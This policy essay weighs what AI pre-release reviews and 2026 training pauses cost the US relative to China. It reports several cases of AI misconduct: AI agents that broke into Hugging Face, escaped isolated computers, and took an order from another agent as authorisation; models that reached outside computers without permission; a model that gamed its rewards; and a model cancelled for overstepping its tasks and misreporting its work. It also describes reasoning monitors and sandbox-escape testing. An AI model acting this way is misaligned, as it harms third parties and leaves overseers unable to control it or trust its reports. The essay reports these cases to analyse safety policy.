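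It also matters a lot whether the government can test a model while the company is still testing it. OpenAI says it spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before launch. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reports that the company's automated search for ways around the safeguards used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. A cluster as powerful as 100,000 A100s would finish that in about seven hours, so a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be why testing took weeks.

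If a company's own tests take three weeks, a 30-day government review adds nine days to the wait when both start on the same day, and 30 days when the review starts after the tests end. The order allows the shorter wait because it lets developers approach the government during development. NewsGhana reports that Microsoft's head of responsible AI said CAISI's expertise complements the company's own testing. Her comment suggests that the two can work together, but it doesn't show that this saves time.

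Developers often change a model in the last weeks before release, so a simultaneous review of an early version may miss faults introduced later. A government that insists on testing the final version gets a more reliable result but delays the release longer.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government's first major intervention after the order relied on its powers over exports rather than on the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used those powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models: Fable 5, which was already on general release, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

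Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 carry out hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, once Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations.

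A sudden 19-day shutdown harms customers more than a 19-day delay before release, because by the time of a shutdown they have built the model into their work. Testers might have found the weakness before release and prevented the shutdown, but Commerce already had a testing agreement with Anthropic, and that agreement did not prevent it.

The GPT-5.6 case is closer to what the order describes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch for 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI instead began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. CAISI ran further tests, and the general release followed on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

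The public waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had planned, close to the 14 days that some in the industry had asked for. This is a far better measurement than the budget estimates because it compares a real release with the company's own plan. The delay equals 7% of a six-month lead, but that probably overstates the lost capability, since the chosen partners had the model throughout and OpenAI could keep using it. The government was involved for longer than 13 days, however, because officials had seen OpenAI's plans and the models' capabilities before 26 June.

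In The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. OpenAI also warned that such restrictions keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems. If attackers already have comparable tools, the United States could regret the delay even with no foreign rival.

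### From a voluntary offer to a customer list

Events in the summer of 2026 give some support to critics who had warned that a small rule would grow. Only 24 days after an order ruled out mandatory clearance, the government vetted the customers for the launch of GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) describes the restrictions on the model as going beyond the voluntary framework. GPT-5.6 was also not an obvious candidate for them. OpenAI said that it fell short of the most dangerous level of hacking ability on the company's own scale, and judging by its version number, it appears to be the kind of incremental release that Sacks had expected the government to leave alone.

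*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, agrees and suggests that OpenAI accepted the government's request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A White House official disputed the licensing claim, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

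It is less clear how much the order is to blame for this. Commerce acted against Fable 5 under export powers it already had, and officials frightened by Mythos might have done the same even if Trump had never signed the order. A published review process could even have made such interventions less likely by giving officials an alternative to an emergency order.

The US government has not published its detailed framework for testing AI models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials had finished it by the 1 August deadline, and predicted that it would resemble the evaluations already under way. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that even the range of models it covered was unclear. Outsiders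 therefore can't tell how many of the 30 days were used in later reviews, or whether those reviews ran alongside the companies' own tests.

Keeping the threshold secret may cause delay, because a company that can't tell whether its next model will cross it may leave time for a review that never happens. The Atlantic Council also fears that companies will stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown. A badly run review would then leave the government knowing less about new models than it did under the old voluntary agreements.

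### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

China has been reviewing models for much longer than the United States has. Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces its AI rules to 2021, when the government began regulating recommendation algorithms, before going on to restrict deepfakes. The most important regulation, which came in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT, covers generative AI that the public uses. Its main purpose is to stop models from producing content that breaks China's censorship rules.

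Under the regulation, developers must register their models with the government and test them before release. In the tests, a model answers thousands of questions on subjects as varied as age discrimination and inciting people to subvert state power. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct". Developers must screen their training data in a similar way.

The rules slowed Chinese companies at first. Some waited several months to learn whether regulators would approve a model. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses of AI.

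When the regulation took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were already far behind the American ones, and the gap seemed likely to grow. Instead, Chinese companies began to produce competitive models that used resources more efficiently. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success cut hundreds of billions of dollars from the value of American technology companies.

Sheehan concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete. The most persuasive part of his case is the comparison with China, whose rules he says are far more burdensome than either version of Trump's order. If Chinese developers could catch up despite compulsory tests and waits of several months, a voluntary 30-day review alone seems very unlikely to end the United States' lead.

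### How far the Chinese evidence goes

Sheehan attributes China's catching up mostly to researchers, money and computing power, and does not claim that regulation helped. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and large companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build at scale. He thinks the same factors explain why American companies, which have far more money and computing power, have regained some of their advantage over the past year.

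Because these other causes also affect the gap, its size can't be used to measure how much the rules slowed Chinese developers. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers narrowed the gap by six months. They might have gained six months from talent and money and lost none to the rules, or gained nine and lost three. The gap would be the same in both cases, even though the reviews caused a substantial delay in the second.

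Copying is another possible cause, though Sheehan's article does not discuss it. A Chinese company waiting for approval can still learn from the latest American release, while a leading American company has less to learn from others during a review. A month of review may therefore set back a leader more than a follower. But when review delays the leader's release, a follower that copies released models has to wait too.

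A comparison of the best models in each country also omits the companies that left, and nobody knows what they would have built. Perhaps they were weak competitors whose engineers were more useful elsewhere, but one of them might have become another DeepSeek.

The Chinese tests are also a poor guide to how demanding tests for catastrophic risks would be. On a test of 2,000 questions, a pass mark of 90% allows 200 wrong answers. A censor may tolerate that, but a government would hardly accept a model that gave useful help with a biological weapon one time in ten. Tests for such abilities also need specialists who try hard to make the model fail, and some of the American methods are secret. These tests could take longer than asking a long list of political questions, or less time if testers check only a few dangerous abilities.

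For the same reason, China's experience is little evidence that an American review would prevent harm. China's rules may have kept chatbots within the limits of censorship without reducing the dangers that worry American officials. Its experience does bear on whether a country can review models before release without falling behind a rival.

In Sheehan's account, Chinese regulators had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022. After years of designing tests and reviewing results, they understood it much better, and enforcement became faster and more reasonable. The delays of the first year may therefore be longer than those that would persist. China also issued narrow rules one at a time and left many details to technical standards, which made mistakes easier to correct.

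The United States may not get the same improvement. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, describes a testing centre with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had lost staff, lacked a permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. A reviewer with so few resources has to choose between delaying companies' releases and reviewing their models less thoroughly.

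### What critics can still claim

China's experience does not support a claim that review has no drawbacks. Sheehan himself reports waits of several months, and a delay that long could use up much of the American lead if it slowed development as well as release. Critics can also point to the loss of companies from the Chinese market.

Another concern is the power that review gives the government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the Chinese system as a warning because registration became a government veto over which AI products people can use and what those products may say. It fears that an American administration could use its control over a company's revenue to extract concessions. A country might regret creating this power even if review never delayed a model, although this concern supports legal limits on the reviewer at least as much as it supports opposing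 testing.

Critics also object on commercial grounds. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Cutting off every foreign user of Fable 5 at once gave those users a reason to look for a supplier that Washington could not shut off. However, RANE's warning is a forecast, and American companies could lose foreign customers without losing their lead in capability.

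Critics cannot yet show that any of the 2026 reviews reduced the American lead, though a small loss is possible. Measurements of the lead differ by several months, so they are much too coarse to detect a delay of 13 days.

The government could reduce some of the remaining uncertainty. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, would make NSA review compulsory but limit it to 30 days, extendable by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. A 60-day review would use up a third of a six-month lead if none of it overlapped with the company's own tests. But the developer would generally also have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, so one with a serious fault to repair could wait longer than 60 days.

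## What the 2026 training pauses cost, and whether Chinese developers gained

Government review mainly delays a model's release. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and paused some training, which is more likely to reduce the United States' lead. Only months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, because it had decided that keeping the promise could make the world less safe.

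### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. It repeated this commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). By GovAI's count, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

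Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made its promise to pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others kept training with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was blunter, telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

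Anthropic still commits to delaying its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. The first rule closely resembles the result in Armstrong's race model, where a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

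Anthropic had therefore concluded that at least one safety commitment was not no-regret. Its opinion carries some weight because the company had built its reputation on caution, but it also had a commercial reason to drop the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, critics accuse the company of breaking a meaningful promise, and one points to the fortunes its leaders stand to make. Another objects that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment at any time.

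The conclusion applies to an open-ended promise to pause, and applies much less to precautions that are easier to take. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The protections that future models might need were harder to achieve. A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible", so a company that promises to pause until it meets such a standard might have to wait for years. Anthropic also feared that a lone pause would persuade nobody, because its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low but did not show that it was high.

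Anthropic's reasoning also doesn't depend on China. If a pause let another American company overtake it, Anthropic would lose a great deal, but the American lead would shrink very little.

### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training after its models gained unauthorised access to outside computers during tests. Most of the training the two companies stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

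The details below come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Details about the autumn come from news reports.

| Company and period | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
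| OpenAI, summer | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August; at most about seven weeks | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own tests; outside tests had resumed by 31 August | Other work on the models |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks; some had not resumed by 31 August | Lower-risk training |
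| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Releases of other models |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Work on the next version |

The seven weeks are an upper limit, counted from the Hugging Face break-in in mid-July, because OpenAI didn't say when the hold on its largest run began. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* rightly calls the August pause narrower than the word implies. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued throughout. But some research stopped for longer than two weeks. On 18 August many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure computers, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental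 runs.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed after 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, during the pause, in the week before 29 September.

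OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised tasks or at telling users what it had done. The launch was due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra than OpenAI had planned.

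Anthropic had also slowed its own work in the spring, before any of these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Most teams met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Counting only the summer pauses omits all this, although moving so many people may have cost the company more than those pauses did.

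### How much of the lead the pauses used up

OpenAI's two-week halt and its 11-day pause add up to 25 days. If each day of pause delayed American progress by a day, the loss would be 20% of a four-month lead, 14% of a six-month lead or 9% of a nine-month lead. If all progress instead depended on the largest run, the loss could be as much as two months, or a third of a six-month lead. In the earlier invented example with a 30% chance that China is racing, the expected loss would be about 3% of the stake for 25 days and 7.5% for two months.

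Both calculations probably overstate the loss to the United States, because they treat OpenAI as the whole American industry. The country's lead depends on its best model, whichever company builds it, and Anthropic continued most of its training. OpenAI also continued enough research to release GPT-6 Astra in early September. But the engineers who rebuilt OpenAI's security were not improving models, and the company admits to "great cost and delays" in its frontier research without giving a figure.

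The new monitoring could delay a developer by about as much as the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. If that work used half of a developer's computing power, total needs would rise by 10%, which would delay the developer by about two weeks under the Institute for Progress's conversion. The financial cost matters far less. Experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face break-in probably took $4–15 million of computing, which is less than 0.1% of the $25 billion that Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost at the low end.

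OpenAI also used part of the September pause to find faults that might have caused a longer stoppage later. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risks, had found other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

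### Whether Chinese models gained ground

Measurements from before and after the pauses show no clear Chinese gain. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the most celebrated Chinese release of the year, came out in July, so most of its training must have been done before OpenAI stopped anything. In hacking, the measured gap between Chinese and American models was four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June, and six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. In late November Ahmed still thought the overall gap might grow. These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that the American lead grew, but a sudden Chinese advance would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

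American models also kept improving. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It also reports a 9% gain on a test of scientific tasks. These are OpenAI's own results, and nobody knows how good the model would have been without the pauses.

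A few months of data can't isolate the effect of the pauses. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so a change of 25 days would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Tighter export controls and new protections against copying could also have widened the gap while the pauses narrowed it. Comparing OpenAI with an American developer that never paused would remove some of these influences, but the two companies would still differ in staff, chips and release schedules.

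### Whether a slower leader also slows its follower

Some supporters of a slowdown argue that China would gain little from it because Chinese developers depend on American progress. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, points to a tension between two popular American claims, that China would overtake the United States if Americans slowed down and that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. If the second claim is right, the United States could slow progress in both countries without a treaty.

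Some evidence supports this, including the Institute for Progress's estimate of what China gains from distillation and how quickly DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1. *America First* expresses confidence that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, but describes its evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets". It proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models that are already public.

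The same essay also says that Chinese laboratories invented several techniques that American ones now use, which is evidence against strong dependence. A shortage of chips also limits Chinese developers. In an interview for the Harvard Kennedy School, a specialist said that American policy, including export controls on chips, had slowed innovation at the leading Chinese laboratories. If the shortage is their main constraint, a larger supply of chips would let them keep improving during an American pause.

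Chinese developers would gain ground at first even if they depended entirely on copying. Suppose they reproduce every American advance six months later, and American progress stops for a month. For the next six months they still have older American advances to copy, so the gap shrinks by a month's worth of progress. They then have nothing new to copy for a month, and the gap returns to its original size. If they relied only on their own research, they would gain the same month and keep it.

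The two accounts therefore predict the same thing for about six months. OpenAI first stopped training in July or August 2026, so the predictions would not differ before early 2027, and nothing that happened to Chinese models by December could show which account is right.

The actual gain was probably somewhere in between. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory might do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one. If so, Chinese developers with nothing to copy would move at about half the American pace and keep about 13 of the 25 days. This figure is rough because it combines an uncertain estimate of research speed with the assumption that OpenAI's pauses stopped all American progress.

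The kind of pause also matters. OpenAI kept selling its products while it stopped training, so Chinese developers could keep learning from them. But cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra left them with no improved Astra to copy until mid-November. *America First* suggests that American companies could preserve their lead by slowing releases while continuing internal work. That might work well, but it would do little about accidents like those of 2026, which involved companies' own tests and research.

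### The dispute over slowing down together

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down jointly and accept outside scrutiny. He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Amodei thought voluntary action by one company would not be enough. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

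His position is consistent with the policy Anthropic adopted in February, since a joint slowdown would remove the danger that careless rivals overtake a careful developer. In August Anthropic had distinguished between pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which needs rules that others can verify. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, instead describes pacing as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. On her definition nobody can calculate the cost in advance, because it depends on how long the safety work takes.

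Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. President Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also called the companies' concerns a hoax. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, considers the risks overblown. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

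David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals, but he did not object to companies slowing down by themselves. He wrote that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, he supported a decision to be responsible, and he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous legal claims after a damaging cyberattack.

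Sacks and Amodei therefore disagree about whether a company can afford to slow down alone. OpenAI's experience gives Sacks some support. The company paused twice and cancelled a release, yet it reported that its November model still beat Anthropic's best on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. But Anthropic had also paused some of its training, and OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks, which makes them weak evidence about the much longer pause that Anthropic feared having to make. Sacks's position also fits poorly with his earlier claim that every month counts, since a voluntary pause delays a company just as regulation would.

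Trump's objection is strongest against a long American slowdown that China does not join. Whether China would join is hard to judge. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes how fears of losing jobs to AI have risen sharply over two years among the public, policy experts and probably senior officials. Those fears might make the government more willing to restrict how businesses use AI, but they don't show that it wants to slow the most advanced research. The public also seems enthusiastic about AI. Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus* cites a survey in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, though it warns that optimism and fear can look the same from outside.

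Chinese leaders have also spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*. This suggests that they would resist an agreement that preserved the American lead. Their position may depend on how large they think that lead is. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 the government has shifted its emphasis between control and growth as its view of China's relative technological strength and economic position has changed. If the government favours growth when it thinks China is behind, it may be least willing to slow down while the American lead is large, which is also when the United States can slow down with the least risk to its lead.

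## Whether an unsafe American system is costly whatever China does

The United States cannot control whether China slows down, so some defenders of safety measures prefer an argument that holds whatever China does. An unsafe American system would do damage whether China is racing, is a fast follower or is cautious, so in each case the United States has a reason to avoid building one.

| Cost of an unsafe American system | China racing | China a fast follower | China cautious |
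|---|---|---|---|
| Damage at home | The same harm, when a rival could exploit it | The same harm, and China may copy the fault along with the model | The same harm |
| Unreliable military or research use | Worst, because the armed forces would depend on the system soonest | Wasted work and slower adoption | Wasted work |
| Forced stop | Uses up part of the lead | Chinese developers catch up for a while | Lost time and money |
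| Political backlash | Could bring strict rules just when speed matters most | Could slow the spread of AI through the economy | Could bring stricter rules than safety requires |
| Lost trust abroad | Allies may refuse to use American systems | Customers may buy Chinese products instead | Customers may prefer the more careful supplier |

An unsafe American system harms the United States whatever China does, but the size of the harm varies. A forced stop weakens the American position most when China is racing, so an accident may do the most damage then. That is also when critics want to spend least on preventing one, since people often treat safety as something a country can pursue only when it has a comfortable lead.

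The events of 2026 are good evidence for the costs of damage and forced stops. The evidence for the other three is weaker.

### What the attack on Hugging Face cost

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

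The agents that attacked Hugging Face also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. But the agents had collected passwords and keys from servers in four regions, and a malicious intruder could have used them to do far more damage.

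The investigation was a large job for both companies. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events and reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It then brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and Redwood Research separately investigated the models' behaviour.

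For the race with China, the most important consequence was delay. OpenAI paused some training, locked away the research model and moved staff to security work. Anthropic also paused after intrusions by its own models. As the table predicts, neither company's reasons for pausing depended on what China was doing.

The attack also shows how unreliable agents hinder research. Many of them had already found the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it. OpenAI says the extra effort did not improve their scores. A laboratory that depends on such agents pays for wasted computing power and then has to check whether it can trust their results.

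Evidence about military use is indirect, because the attack began in a research test. One agent recognised that it had no permission to attack a real company and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An army would have little use for a weapon that accepts orders from any machine. But armed forces would presumably use a finished product, and the July agents lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions.

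### Weaker evidence of backlash and lost trust

Political pressure on AI companies grew in the autumn. *AI #189*, a newsletter by thezvi, describes a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept their worries private were speaking up as others did. Examples that week included a resignation and a day of testimony in New York City. But OpenAI also fired three safety employees, and opponents attacked people and groups associated with AI safety.

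By early December, the consequences for developers were still mild. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei had set out five things AI legislation should include, and that OpenAI had agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's work from within. Neither stops a company from training or selling a model. The July attack probably added to the pressure on developers, as did many other things, including fears about jobs.

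People who want both AI safety and American leadership often argue that safety would win trust abroad. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that a clear American lead on safety could make American products more attractive in world markets. They compare this with the space race, when the United States competed hard but also helped build international institutions such as the satellite organisation Intelsat. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) goes further, claiming that public trust and safety, rather than speed, will decide the contest. It adds that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to use, but it credits industrial policy for China's position, so this is not evidence that buyers reward safer models.

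Customers do move to Chinese suppliers, but mostly for other reasons. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes the popularity of Chinese models to low prices and demand for capable open models. The April figures predate the July attack, so the attack cannot have caused them.

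One customer did change supplier during the attack, because of a safety measure. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading AI models, but their filters blocked the work because it contained attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model running on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those filters, so even the victim of the attack did not stop working with OpenAI. The Fable 5 shutdown, another precaution, may also have led customers abroad to change supplier.

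Lost trust is therefore the least convincing cost in the table. A far worse accident might drive customers away, but the 2026 record contains little evidence that safety failures have done so yet.

### Abiri's case against trading safety for speed

Abiri, a law professor, makes the most developed version of the argument. He accepts his opponents' goal of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He thinks deregulation makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than a hasty release takes away.

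Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that American and Chinese models' test scores have converged. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later. These figures exaggerate the change, because the gap on any test must shrink as both countries' models approach full marks. He also uses percentage gaps in leaderboard ratings, which have the same flaw as the 2.7% figure from Stanford. But his conclusion that leads last for months, not decades, agrees with the better measurements. Falling prices also help followers. The cost of using a model of a given standard fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

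Abiri gives evidence for and against the claim that rules slow developers. Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months. Once companies knew what paperwork to submit, most leading Chinese models got through the process within weeks. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Abiri credits clear procedures, fixed deadlines and proper funding.

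The drug example shows that good administration can make a review much shorter, but a 9.9-month review of an AI system would still outlast most estimates of the American lead. Abiri also cites a British scheme that lets financial companies test new products under supervision. Companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though they may have been better companies to begin with. He concedes that badly designed rules do harm, citing American banking rules that raised costs by more than $50 billion a year. His evidence refutes the claim that all regulation is ruinous, but it can't show that any particular AI rule would impose little burden.

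Abiri's main argument is that deregulation harms security itself. He expects it to make disinformation and hacking easier in the near term and biological weapons more accessible after that, and eventually to leave countries with systems they cannot control. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices, a small example of the near-term danger. He concludes that governments that deregulate are accepting "permanent risks for temporary benefits".

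But a short lead, which weakens the case for racing, also limits how long one country's rules can protect anybody. If AI capabilities spread to rivals within months, dangerous capabilities spread too, and American safeguards can keep them out of circulation only until someone else builds an equivalent model. A rule that makes American companies label artificial images doesn't bind a foreign propagandist with an open-weight model.

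Safeguards on the leading model may still be valuable. If the next-best developer is seven months behind, they give defenders about seven months to repair software or prepare treatments. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to soon match the abilities its agents showed in July.

Brundage and Werner accept that China will have powerful AI, even if American systems stay ahead. They think export controls on chips only postpone this. They therefore want the United States to compete with China and cooperate with it on dangers both countries share, such as a terrorist using AI to design a disease.

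Like Arbel and Tokson, Brundage and Werner warn that American behaviour could change China's. If Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or merge its developers into one national champion. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner thought Beijing did not yet see it as one. If they are right about the danger, a reckless American push could turn China from a fast follower into a racer, and every forced stop would then hurt the United States more.

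In his 2026 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Speed Isn't Working as an AI Strategy*, Michael Mazarr argues that the United States should reconsider what success in AI would look like.

### Safeguards that failed, and one that might have worked

A critic can accept every cost in the table and still reject a particular safety measure, because the harm might happen even with the measure in place. For example, the attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its models for dangerous abilities, which is one of the measures people most often call no-regret. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do, and the attack would not have happened without the test.

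Other precautions failed too. The agents escaped from isolated computers that OpenAI had checked. In early July, the company's security team rebuilt a damaged internal service that the agents had been misusing, but the agents were misusing it again by 8 July. An internal team had noticed suspicious behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

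One safeguard might have prevented the attack. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Before July, the company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI made it about its own product, after studying the attack and using what it learned to improve its monitoring. An alert is also useless if nobody responds, as the warnings in May showed. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

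A measure still has to reduce accident risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks, and the table shows only that an accident would do some harm in every column. If a measure prevents no accidents, the country will regret it in all three columns, however terrible an accident would be.

### Who pays for an accident

David Sacks says companies have selfish reasons to be careful. OpenAI paused training and tightened its security after the attack without a government order, which partly supports him. If companies already suffer all the harm their accidents cause, a safety rule would mostly add paperwork.

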